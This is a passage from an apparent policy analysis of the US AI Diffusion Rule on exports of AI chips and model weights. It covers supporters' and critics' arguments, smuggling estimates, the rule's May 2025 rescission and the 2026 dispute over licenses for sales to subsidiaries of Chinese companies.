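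The strongest argument for BIS's approach is that it could reach data centers abroad. Congress has little direct authority over a Malaysian company's server in Malaysia, but the company needed American-designed chips, and BIS controlled whether it could have them. BIS could use that control to demand guards, audits and staff vetting that American inspectors could not otherwise have required there. It could do so before any controlled weights arrived, so that the data center would be secure when they did.

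This gave the government more leverage than it had from any other source, and the leverage would have lasted as long as the operator wanted more chips. An operator with all the chips it needed would have had less to lose, though it would still have needed replacements and newer chips. BIS's influence also depended on the lack of a good substitute for American chips.

American developers could avoid the conditions more easily by keeping their newest weights in the United States and serving foreign customers over the internet, since BIS did not restrict API access. Distant customers might have waited slightly longer for each answer. The weights would have stayed out of reach of foreign governments and foreign data center staff, but the rule probably did not require anyone to secure the facilities that held them.

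## Would the limits have kept chips from China or driven buyers to Chinese suppliers?

The public argument over the rule was mostly about chips. Supporters expected the limits to keep American chips away from China, while critics expected them to push other countries toward Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. BIS never enforced the limits, so nobody can check either prediction directly. The closest test is the four months between January and May 2025, when buyers and sellers expected the rule to take effect. Later evidence on supply and demand comes from a market without the rule.

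### What supporters expected

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is the most detailed company defense of the limits. Anthropic told BIS that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries to buy controlled chips and pass them on. Earlier controls covered only certain countries, so a buyer could set up in a country that wasn't covered. Anthropic thought a worldwide license requirement would make this much harder.

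The German research institute MERICS expected the country allocations to help too, because a country with a limited supply of chips would be reluctant to sell any to China. That incentive would have been weaker for a smuggler, who keeps the profit from a diverted chip while the whole country bears the loss. Even the country might not have lost out, because under BIS's counting rules a chip that went missing or left the country no longer counted toward its allocation. The country could have applied to replace the chip, though BIS might have refused if it suspected smuggling.

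Anthropic also wanted data centers to stay in the United States. It pointed to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, two industries that Chinese companies now dominate, and to the US share of world chip production, which fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Some governments were offering hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to companies that built AI data centers in their countries. Anthropic thought that without limits, the United States might depend on foreign data centers within three to five years. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, drew the same lesson from the chip industry in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview recorded when the rule came out, though he was thinking mainly of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

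Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, shared this concern. They later asked the administration to ensure that any replacement rule kept incentives for companies to put most of their frontier training compute in the United States.

Whether the limits would have moved data centers to America depends on what was scarce. If chips were scarce, every chip kept out of Malaysia would have gone to another buyer, quite possibly an American one. If electricity or finished data centers were scarce, other buyers might have had no place to install it. Anthropic said both chips and power equipment were in short supply. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, speaking in the same interview as Goodrich, thought that Western data centers would not have room for many of the chips and that Nvidia would lose the sales. In that case, the limits would have raised the American share of the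 world's AI compute partly by reducing the total.

The remaining argument was about bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, describe the rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage for deals with other countries. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, likewise describes computing power as leverage for shaping how AI spreads. Anthropic wanted to use this leverage more explicitly. It proposed that any country with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. The country would align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

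Anthropic stood to gain commercially from limits on foreign buyers, because it needs a great deal of compute and described American AI companies in its comment as short of it. It also asked BIS to make part of the rule stricter by reducing the number of chips that a company in a capped country could buy without a license.

Both sides cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model a week after BIS issued the rule, as evidence. *America Last* (2025), by the American cloud company Oracle, argued that limits on the global chip supply could constrain China only if the US lead was large enough, and that DeepSeek's success cast doubt on whether it was. Anthropic replied that DeepSeek had built its first large cluster from 10,000 A100s bought before the controls, and that its founder called the chip embargo the company's main constraint. The founder's statement is good evidence that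 chips mattered.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. It cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that, after late 2021, training compute grew threefold a year for Chinese models and fivefold a year for American ones. But the first controls on these chips came in October 2022, about a year after the slowdown began, so something else must have started it.

### What critics feared

Nvidia had the most to lose, and it attacked the rule on the day BIS released it. It said the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs. The complaint about gaming PCs was mostly wrong, because gaming cards had a license exception. Heim pointed out in the ChinaTalk interview that gamers in India or Saudi Arabia would have noticed no change.

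Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive, made the most dramatic prediction. He wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, before BIS had published the final text, that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 percent "and hand it to the Chinese". That figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that over three quarters of the world's AI data center capacity was in the United States and the partner countries, which could buy as many chips as they wanted under the rule. Even if US firms had lost every sale to every capped country, they would have lost far less than 80 percent of the market.

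Oracle had reason to worry about its own business. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) compared the plans of large American cloud companies with the shares of computing power that a universal validated end user could place abroad. They found Oracle "way over the limitations". Patel also said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was one of Oracle's top customers.

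The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chip makers' trade group, focused on how the allocations would work. It objected that India would get the same allocation as Luxembourg. It also expected companies to apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, to secure a share and keep competitors out. BIS had tried to prevent this by requiring a purchase order with each application, but a large company can easily place a large order. The group's concern about competition was also reasonable, because the UVEU limits favored the biggest cloud companies and smaller ones would have found the program's security requirements harder to meet.

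The association said that the capped group included more than twenty NATO allies, but by the rule's list it included 19.

Microsoft's blog post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025) argued for dropping the limits on quantity but keeping the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on use, which it said helped prevent diversion to China. Its main argument was that customers choosing a cloud provider want to be confident that they can buy more computing power in five years' time, and BIS had set no allocations beyond 2027. Microsoft said that customers in capped countries were already worried, and that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025), the company's president, Brad Smith, wrote that Beijing was using the rule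 to argue that "countries can't rely on the US".

This argument is better than Oracle's because it doesn't require anyone to reach the limits. A country that expected to use a tenth of its allocation might still have looked for a second supplier if it thought Washington could tighten the rule later. The argument is also much harder to test. Microsoft didn't name any customer that had chosen a Chinese supplier, nor did Nvidia in its statement or Glueck in his post.

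Heim and Goodrich were cautious about the companies' complaints. Heim noted that American firms had never protested so publicly against export controls, and that they might be facing real losses or might simply see a chance to defeat the rule under a new administration. Goodrich suggested watching what the companies told their shareholders, since firms had called earlier controls catastrophic and then told investors they expected no effect.

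### How the capped countries reacted

Europeans complained about their status under the rule as much as about supply. BIS had put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the capped group. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a European Parliament debate, reports that members saw a threat to the single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. A German company could have sent H100s to a Dutch one without a license, but would have needed a license or another exception to send them to a Polish one.

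The Polish government objected most vocally. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital minister, called the decision "irresponsible" and complained that Washington could not give a specific reason for it, according to GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, in Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), took the message to be that countries like Poland should forget about developing their own superintelligence. Sankowski was right that a fixed allocation would have kept Poland from competing with the largest American developers. But few countries of Poland's size were likely to try, and 50,000 H100s was a substantial number at the time. Goodrich pointed out that the newest supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, the US laboratory that models nuclear weapons, had about 44,000 GPUs.

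Poland's response also gives some direct evidence about leverage. Its officials raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance, and Standerski thought Poland had a good chance of joining the partner group. So the limits did lead a government to talk to the US, but Poland was asking for better treatment, and the rule had no procedure for a capped country to become a partner. Anthropic seems to have seen this weakness, because it recommended letting countries with good security move up.

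Similarly, ORF America, the Washington affiliate of an Indian think tank, argued that the rule would damage the United States' reputation as a reliable technology partner for countries like India and Brazil. BIS also hoped to build closer ties through chips, so it offered larger allocations to governments that signed agreements. But ORF America thought help with infrastructure would do more for American influence.

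John Villasenor made the broadest version of the economic case in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), arguing that the rule would create an artificial shortage in about 150 countries. He expected each universal validated end user to concentrate on three large markets because of the 7 percent limit per country, using up 21 of the 25 percent it could place in capped countries. Most other capped countries would get very little from these companies, although they would still have had their own allocations and the exception for small orders.

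Villasenor also predicted that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would develop supply chains outside American control. That would have taken a long time, because the foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American tools, and nearly every factory able to make advanced chips uses those tools. A country that wanted to avoid the limits before 2028 would have had to buy from China.

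### Would demand have reached the limits?

Most capped countries would probably have ordered fewer chips by 2027 than their allocation allowed. Poland is the best-documented case. According to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025), Standerski said that Poland would use less than 10 percent of its limit in 2025 and that the limit would not hold back Polish AI development that year or the next, but he was worried about later years.

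A single foreign investment could quickly have taken a country from using a tenth of its allocation to using most of it. Microsoft announced a $700 million expansion of its Polish data centers in February 2025. At about $25,000 per H100, that sum would buy 28,000 of them, more than half of Poland's allocation. Microsoft would have spent much of the money on buildings and ordinary servers, however, and its chips would not have counted against the allocation if it had become a universal validated end user.

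Countries with large data center industries were in a different position. Patel and his colleagues estimated that AI chips would account for more than five gigawatts of data center capacity in the capped countries by 2027. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so a country allocation corresponds to about 70 megawatts:

50,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 70 megawatts

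5,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 71 country allocations

The combined allocations of the more than one hundred capped countries could have covered all of this demand if it had been spread evenly, but it was not. In Malaysia alone, developers were adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Even if only a tenth of that capacity had held chips that counted toward the allocation, Malaysia would have needed 300 megawatts, more than four times its basic allocation and more than twice the doubled one. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so they would have used up the allocation with even less electricity.

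Patel and colleagues saw similar growth in India, Brazil and the Middle East. Under these plans, the countries most likely to reach their allocations by 2027 were Malaysia, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and possibly Singapore. The list is short but includes most of the capped countries where anyone was planning very large AI data centers.

Later events support this estimate for the Gulf. In May 2025, days after BIS announced that it would drop the rule, Reuters and others reported a preliminary deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times the basic allocation for all three years combined. The deal was only a plan, however, and many of the chips might have entered under UVEU status because American cloud companies would have owned most of them.

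Exporters had already needed a license for every shipment of controlled chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates since October 2023. Patel and colleagues concluded that the rule gave buyers in these countries more ways to get chips, but took away unrestricted access from buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The complaint that BIS was closing a market therefore fits Southeast Asia much better than the Gulf.

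The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's allocation, and the arithmetic supports this. According to Patel and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 GB200s, Nvidia's newest system at the time, would have been enough and would have cost around $1 billion. BIS replied that such a company should become a validated end user, whose chips would not count toward the allocation. That would have worked only if approval came in time. Four government departments had to review each application, and a company that needed chips while it waited would have had to take them from the allocation.

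The limits on validated end users could also have slowed construction. Patel and colleagues thought the largest American cloud companies were highly unlikely to reach the overall limits on their share of computing power abroad. But they calculated that Microsoft's plans in Malaysia would bring it to the 7 percent limit for a single country, so Microsoft could not have taken over much of the capacity that local companies would have to give up.

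The limits would have constrained a few important countries and left most others unaffected. Supporters intended this, since they wanted to keep the largest planned clusters in the United States. Villasenor's description of 150 countries short of chips was therefore wrong for most of them, at least until 2027.

### Could China have supplied the difference?

Chinese suppliers could have benefited from Malaysia or India reaching its limit only if they had chips to sell. ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), a commentary from a Washington technology policy think tank, assumed that foreign suppliers would meet any demand above the limits. There is little sign that Chinese companies could have met that demand in early 2025.

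Goodrich said China had one or perhaps two factories making advanced processors, about two or three generations behind the leading ones, and was years behind in high-bandwidth memory. These factories could not fill orders from Chinese companies such as Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic said that only about 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were produced without defects.

Official estimates of Huawei's output were low. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Anthropic's figures. That gives it a TPP of 12,480, about four fifths of an H100's:

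200,000 × 12,480 ≈ 2.5 billion TPP

2.5 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 3.2 country allocations

Huawei's whole output for the year would therefore have matched the basic allocations of three capped countries, with nothing left for China. Some outside estimates of its output were several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stockpile of chip parts made in Taiwan. Four times as many chips would have matched the allocations of about 13 countries, but Chinese buyers wanted those chips too.

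Chinese companies' purchases of American chips show how much demand Chinese suppliers left unmet. Anthropic cites reports that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, and that Chinese firms had ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before the Trump administration restricted the chip in April 2025. The H20 is much slower than the H100, so companies with enough good Chinese chips would have had little reason to order so many.

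The supply of Chinese chips was still limited in 2026. According to an estimate cited by the Institute for Security and Technology, Chinese factories would make less than half the number of H200-class chips that year that China could buy under the new American policy. But China's output was growing, and a government can export chips despite a shortage at home. Goodrich thought Beijing might tell Chinese companies to use more H20s and export a smaller number of Chinese chips to some prominent projects abroad, so it could claim the American rule was failing.

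Buyers would also have had practical reasons to avoid Huawei. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand, say, would have the skills to rewrite all its programs for Huawei's platform. Heim had searched a database of about 700 AI systems, 260 of which had hardware information, and found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910. The 910C does half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, according to Anthropic. The difference would matter less in the Gulf, where electricity is cheap, than in Singapore.

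A capped country that had used up its allocation had an easier alternative in Nvidia's H20. H20s did not count toward the allocation, so the country could have bought as many as Nvidia would sell. Goodrich expected developing countries that wanted to avoid licensing to buy H20s, because many national AI projects mainly needed chips for inference. Up to 2027, buyers who could not get controlled Nvidia chips would therefore most likely have bought other Nvidia chips.

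The critics had a stronger case about the longer term. Microsoft compared the risk to 5G telecommunications equipment, where Chinese companies had expanded rapidly abroad about a decade earlier. Once a country has trained its engineers on one supplier's software, switching to another is expensive. Heim accepted that the rule was most likely to fail this way, because officials might see that China had few chips to export in 2025 and assume that this would still be true later. He wanted the government to monitor Chinese exports and adjust the limits if those exports grew. BIS had promised annual reviews, which would have allowed such adjustments, but if it acted only after customers had switched, it might have been too late to win them back.

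Chinese companies can also compete without exporting chips. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who had joined Anthropic, described a competition over whose AI the rest of the world uses, as well as one to build the best models. Chinese open-weight models are free to download, and they can run on American chips. A limit on those chips would have left a company in Jakarta with less computing power for any model, and perhaps more reason to choose an efficient Chinese one.

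### How much smuggling would the rule have stopped?

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reached China. Glueck called fears of diversion unfounded, arguing that cloud companies watch chips that earn them money and that huge data centers are impossible to hide. That argument is fair for a data center run by Oracle but weak for a small server dealer that sells its stock and closes.

In the best-known estimate, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist concluded in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. The middle figure is nearly three times one country's allocation under the rule. According to Patel and colleagues, a meaningful number of H100s were also available to rent from clouds inside China.

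Criminal cases account for a small part of this. In Singapore, prosecutors brought a fraud case over $390 million of servers, which Anthropic says were meant for DeepSeek. At $30,000 per chip, the servers could have held at most 13,000 chips, and probably fewer, since the price included other parts. In the United States, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case involving H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. Those chips were worth at least $160 million, which is about 5,300 chips at the same price.

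Other well-known examples of smuggling are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic cites an operation that sent 53,000 American chips to China through a South Korean company. The chips were worth $12 million, about $230 each, so they cannot have been AI processors like the H100. Anthropic also mentions a woman who hid processors in a fake pregnancy belly, but those were ordinary Intel desktop chips. Goodrich repeated a more relevant story, in which Nvidia inspected a new data center and found its chips in place, but the owners packed everything up and shipped it out after Nvidia left.

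The rule would have made this kind of fraud harder. Validated end users would have had to account for their chips twice a year and allow on-site inspections. For other buyers, BIS would at least have had a license application or a certificate to investigate. Heim also described a way to check a chip's location by sending it signals from computers at known locations and timing the replies. A chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to a computer in Kuala Lumpur as quickly as a chip in Kuala Lumpur can.

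Small orders were the obvious weak point, because a buyer in a capped country could get about 1,700 H100s a year, worth around $40 million, without a license. To obtain the 140,000 chips in the middle estimate, smugglers would have needed 83 shell companies, each using its full allowance. Patel and colleagues note that Huawei had already used a complicated web of shell companies to buy other controlled goods, and they expected smuggling in small quantities to continue with "more of a paper trail". Anthropic also considered this a loophole and asked BIS to reduce the allowance, without proposing a number.

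The rule would have sent BIS many more records, but these would have been useful only if someone checked them. BIS had few enforcement staff for the number of companies involved. Anthropic, Microsoft and the Semiconductor Industry Association disagreed about nearly everything else in the rule, but all three raised doubts about BIS's resources or asked for more. Smugglers could also have moved to a partner country, where buyers needed only a one-time certificate and had no limit on quantity. Smuggling would have been harder in Japan or Germany than in the countries smugglers had been using, because Japan and Germany enforce their own export controls more strictly.

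Most of these safeguards did not depend on the country allocations. BIS could have required licenses, inspections and reports without deciding how many chips India should have. Microsoft took this position, and the evidence on smuggling mostly supports it. The allocations would have limited how many chips a careless country could lose, but 50,000 H100s would still have been valuable to any smuggler who could get them.

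China also got American computing power without smuggling. Measured by TPP, the million H20s that Nvidia legally shipped there in 2024 equal about 150,000 H100s, slightly more than the middle estimate for smuggled chips that year. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, and the rule still allowed this for inference. Even perfect enforcement of the limits would not have stopped the H20 sales or the rentals for inference.

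### Did any buyer switch to a Chinese supplier?

There is no clear case of a buyer switching to Chinese suppliers because of the rule. Goodrich said in January 2025 that nobody had found a data center outside China that ran entirely on Chinese AI chips and was equivalent to at least 10,000 to 20,000 H100s. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025), unnamed industry experts in Poland warned that the limits might push countries toward Chinese suppliers. The Polish government, however, was asking Washington for more American chips at the time.

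The Semiconductor Industry Association supported its warning with two examples of Chinese companies expanding abroad. The first was a Huawei data center in Egypt, which the press had reported in May 2024, eight months before the rule. The second was a set of new AI products that Alibaba's cloud business offered to foreign customers in January 2025, about a week after BIS released the rule, too soon for the rule to have caused the expansion. The examples show that Chinese companies wanted these markets, but not that the limits helped them.

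Malaysia came closest to being a real example of a buyer turning to a Chinese supplier. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that the country would build a national AI system with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. The government distanced itself from the announcement within about a day. If all 3,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have equaled less than 5 percent of Malaysia's allocation under the rule. The rule is also unlikely to have caused the plan, because BIS had said a week before the announcement that it would not enforce the rule. BIS had warned companies at the same time that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls, and that warning may have had more to do with Malaysia's change of mind.

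The lack of clear cases of buyers switching to Chinese suppliers is only weak evidence against the critics. Companies plan data centers years ahead, and no country had come near its allocation by May 2025. Many buyers also expected President Trump to change the rule, so they had good reason to wait before rewriting their software for Huawei's chips.

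## Why was the rule withdrawn, and when did it legally end?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS under President Trump announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS also promised a regulation formally rescinding the rule, and a replacement at some later date. It completed the formal rescission 18 months later.

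### The reasons BIS gave

BIS gave two reasons for withdrawing the rule in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

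BIS gave no figures for the burden. Four months earlier, it had estimated in the rule's preamble that the rule would add about 800 paperwork submissions. That is a small number for a worldwide license requirement, but it leaves out lost sales and the cost of bringing data centers up to BIS's security standard, which mattered more to the companies that complained.

The second reason is better supported. Poland and the European Commission objected to their status at least as much as to the limits, and BIS had put more than a hundred countries in the capped group.

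Neither reason concerns model weights. The press release does not mention them, and BIS dropped the control on them without explaining why.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced the rescission "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, June 2026) that Trump's officials disliked the rule's complexity. Gulf governments also wanted far more chips than the basic allocation, and Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. The approaching compliance date explains the timing as well as a wish to please his hosts would. The law firm O'Melveny expected the administration to replace the blanket limits with chip rules and caps negotiated with individual countries.

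### The guidance on Huawei, smuggling and training

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day. Guidance explains how BIS interprets existing regulations, so BIS can use it to warn companies but not to create a new license requirement.

One document concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) identifies its legal basis as General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to deal in an item when they know that someone has violated export controls in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably needed a US license to have these chips made, because the process relied on American technology, and had not obtained one. A company that bought or ran an Ascend chip could then violate the controls itself, even if it had no other connection with the United States. BIS updated the press release within three days,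 and the version on its website has milder wording, describing the document as alerting industry to "the risks" of using Chinese AI chips.

The guidance on diversion listed warning signs in transactions and customer behavior, and checks that exporters should make before shipping. It addressed the same problem as the AI Diffusion Rule's reporting requirements but left record-keeping to the companies.

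The remaining document was a BIS policy statement on chips used to train AI models. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* traces it to the catch-all controls in Part 744 of the regulations, under which an exporter may need a license because of what it knows about the end use. The statement also threatened foreign companies that train certain models for Chinese customers. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS could put such a company on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special license requirements, if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could do this even if the company had not broken any export rule.

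This policy statement was the closest BIS came to replacing the clauses that had joined the chip and weight controls. Those clauses depended on the size of the training run and the location of the customer's headquarters, both of which a cloud company can check. It is much harder for the company to tell whether a customer's general-purpose model will one day help a military intelligence service. The policy statement did cover small but dangerous models, which the threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed. None of the three documents dealt with copying a finished model's weights.

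### Eighteen months on the books

BIS could not repeal the rule by press release, and it seems to have been unsure at first how to describe what it had done. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision, compares the PDF of the press release, dated 12 May, in which Commerce had "initiated" a rescission, with the webpage version, dated 13 May, in which it had "announced" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished.

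Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS had given no timeline for a replacement rule and no indication of its content. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities ranging from a stricter worldwide system without tiers to new controls aimed only at smuggling centers such as Southeast Asia. By July 2025, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* was reporting that there might be no replacement at all. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* found that exporters still faced "significant uncertainty" in January 2026.

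BIS had meanwhile stated in the government's regulatory agenda that it intended to rescind only "portions" of the rule and write a more streamlined framework. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS, newly titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", on 26 February 2026. But there was still no replacement in June. Hawkins reports that the administration had twice drafted a replacement without issuing it.

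Procedural requirements do not explain the delay. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change its regulations without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, and BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule that way. BIS was also able to issue a separate rule on chip sales to China in January 2026.

A likelier explanation is that officials disagreed about what should follow the rule and could not safely delete it without a substitute. In January 2025, BIS had rewritten the older license requirement for top chips, which covered China and several dozen other countries, as a single paragraph covering the whole world. Deleting that paragraph without replacing it would have removed the main license requirement for selling H100s to China.

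In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for voting it down. Commerce replied that the press release was only a first step, relying on a court test for when an agency's action is final enough to sue over.

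GAO rejected that test because the act concerns Congress's oversight of agencies, not a private party's right to sue. It agreed that the planned rescission was unfinished and so not yet open to review. The non-enforcement policy, however, applied to every exporter and took effect at once, and Commerce had not asked for comments or called it a draft. GAO therefore concluded on 12 May 2026, about a year after the announcement, that Commerce should have submitted the policy to Congress.

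The decision confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule was still the law, even though BIS, the agency responsible for it, had promised not to enforce it. It did not bring the rule back into use, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce a regulation and Trump could have vetoed any resolution against his own administration's policy. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that exporters had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. In principle, a later administration could have taken a different view of sales made in the meantime.

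### Did Chinese subsidiaries still need a license?

This position was harmless for most exporters, since a company shipping chips to a Brazilian university had little reason to fear that BIS would break its promise. But it caused serious trouble over sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

BIS had required licenses for sales of advanced chips to these subsidiaries since 17 November 2023, under section 744.23 of the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule made part of this section redundant by requiring a license for every export of a top chip. BIS therefore limited section 744.23 to high-bandwidth memory and the less powerful chips in ECCN 3A090.b, and left the top chips to the worldwide requirement in section 742.6.

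Then BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, and the regulations, read literally, produced an absurd result. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still needed a license for a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 4, but it was no longer clear that BIS required one for an H100, which has five times the processing power.

| Period | Provision covering an H100 sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Did BIS enforce it? |
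|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 to 14 May 2025 | Section 744.23, on buyers with Chinese headquarters | Yes |
| 15 May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | Section 742.6, the worldwide requirement | Disputed |
| 31 May to 18 November 2026 | Section 742.6, the worldwide requirement | Yes, according to BIS guidance |

The question became public through an anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, "The floodgates have quietly opened". It argued that Chinese companies now faced effectively no restrictions on getting the most advanced AI chips. According to Hawkins, people outside the administration wrote the memo, and it spread quickly through the government.

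BIS responded two days later in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for top chips. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had only moved it from one section to another. The non-enforcement policy applied to what was new in the rule, so it had never covered sales to companies with Chinese headquarters.

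This reading has considerable support. In January 2026, well before the memo, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had set out a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies located outside China, which would make little sense if those companies needed no license. Some exporters had also kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. The opposite reading would mean that anyone could have shipped H100s to Shanghai without a license, because the requirement for direct sales to China had moved into the same worldwide paragraph that BIS would have stopped enforcing. Nobody seems to have believed such shipments were allowed.

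But BIS had not drawn this distinction in May 2025. In its guidance a year later, BIS said it had announced that it would not enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". The order in the press release was not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, with no exception for the parts that restated older controls. Hawkins reports that people widely understood BIS to be still enforcing the controls on the 45 countries covered since 2023, but that BIS said nothing about customers elsewhere. Some of Trump's officials thought that sales to Chinese subsidiaries outside those countries had been legal until the Sunday notice.

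The memo also asserted, without evidence, that BIS had confirmed the gap to a company in a written advisory opinion that spring. A BIS official told Hawkins that this was false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written form, the official did not deny it and said the agency was reviewing its records.

These sales legally needed a license throughout, because the worldwide requirement was still in force. The dispute was over how far BIS's promise not to enforce it extended. BIS's account of what it meant is more plausible, but BIS drafted the promise loosely enough that a company could have read it the other way in good faith. Good faith may not have protected the company much, however. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warned that BIS could now bring cases on a strict liability basis, without having to prove that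 the exporter intended to break the rules.

### Did the chips actually go?

Nobody has publicly established how many top chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the disputed year. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters quote one anonymous chip-industry source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale. Five days later, Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

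If the Reuters source was right, the quantity was very large by the AI Diffusion Rule's standards. Two hundred thousand Nvidia B200s come to about 7.2 billion TPP, nine times the basic allocation Malaysia would have received for three years.

Nvidia could not have used the gap because BIS had sent it and its competitor AMD separate letters requiring licenses for sales to Chinese customers anywhere. But most buyers get these chips inside servers assembled by other companies, and the letters did not bind those companies. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said that the company's partners had always acted as if it did not exist. BIS evidently thought the server makers needed clarification, and on 17 June it added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered servers and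 other products containing top chips as well as the chips themselves.

BIS also wrote that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, took this to suggest that American firms had illicitly sold chips to Chinese ones. BIS might equally have been taking a precaution because it did not know what had been sold. Chinese subsidiaries could leave any chips they had bought during that year where they were.

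The memo described another gap, which affected chip factories. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had manufactured millions of processors for a customer that passed them to Huawei. The Biden administration responded with a separate rule that required factories to presume an advanced processor was a controlled data center chip unless the customer met certain conditions. That presumption matters only if a controlled chip needs a license for its destination, and for much of the world the license requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, argued that BIS had in effect nullified the factory rule by not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

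BIS denied this too, and said it had not rescinded any part of the factory rule. Its May guidance helped with orders from openly Chinese companies but did little about front companies that hid their Chinese owners, which the factory rule was meant to catch.

### The repeal of November 2026

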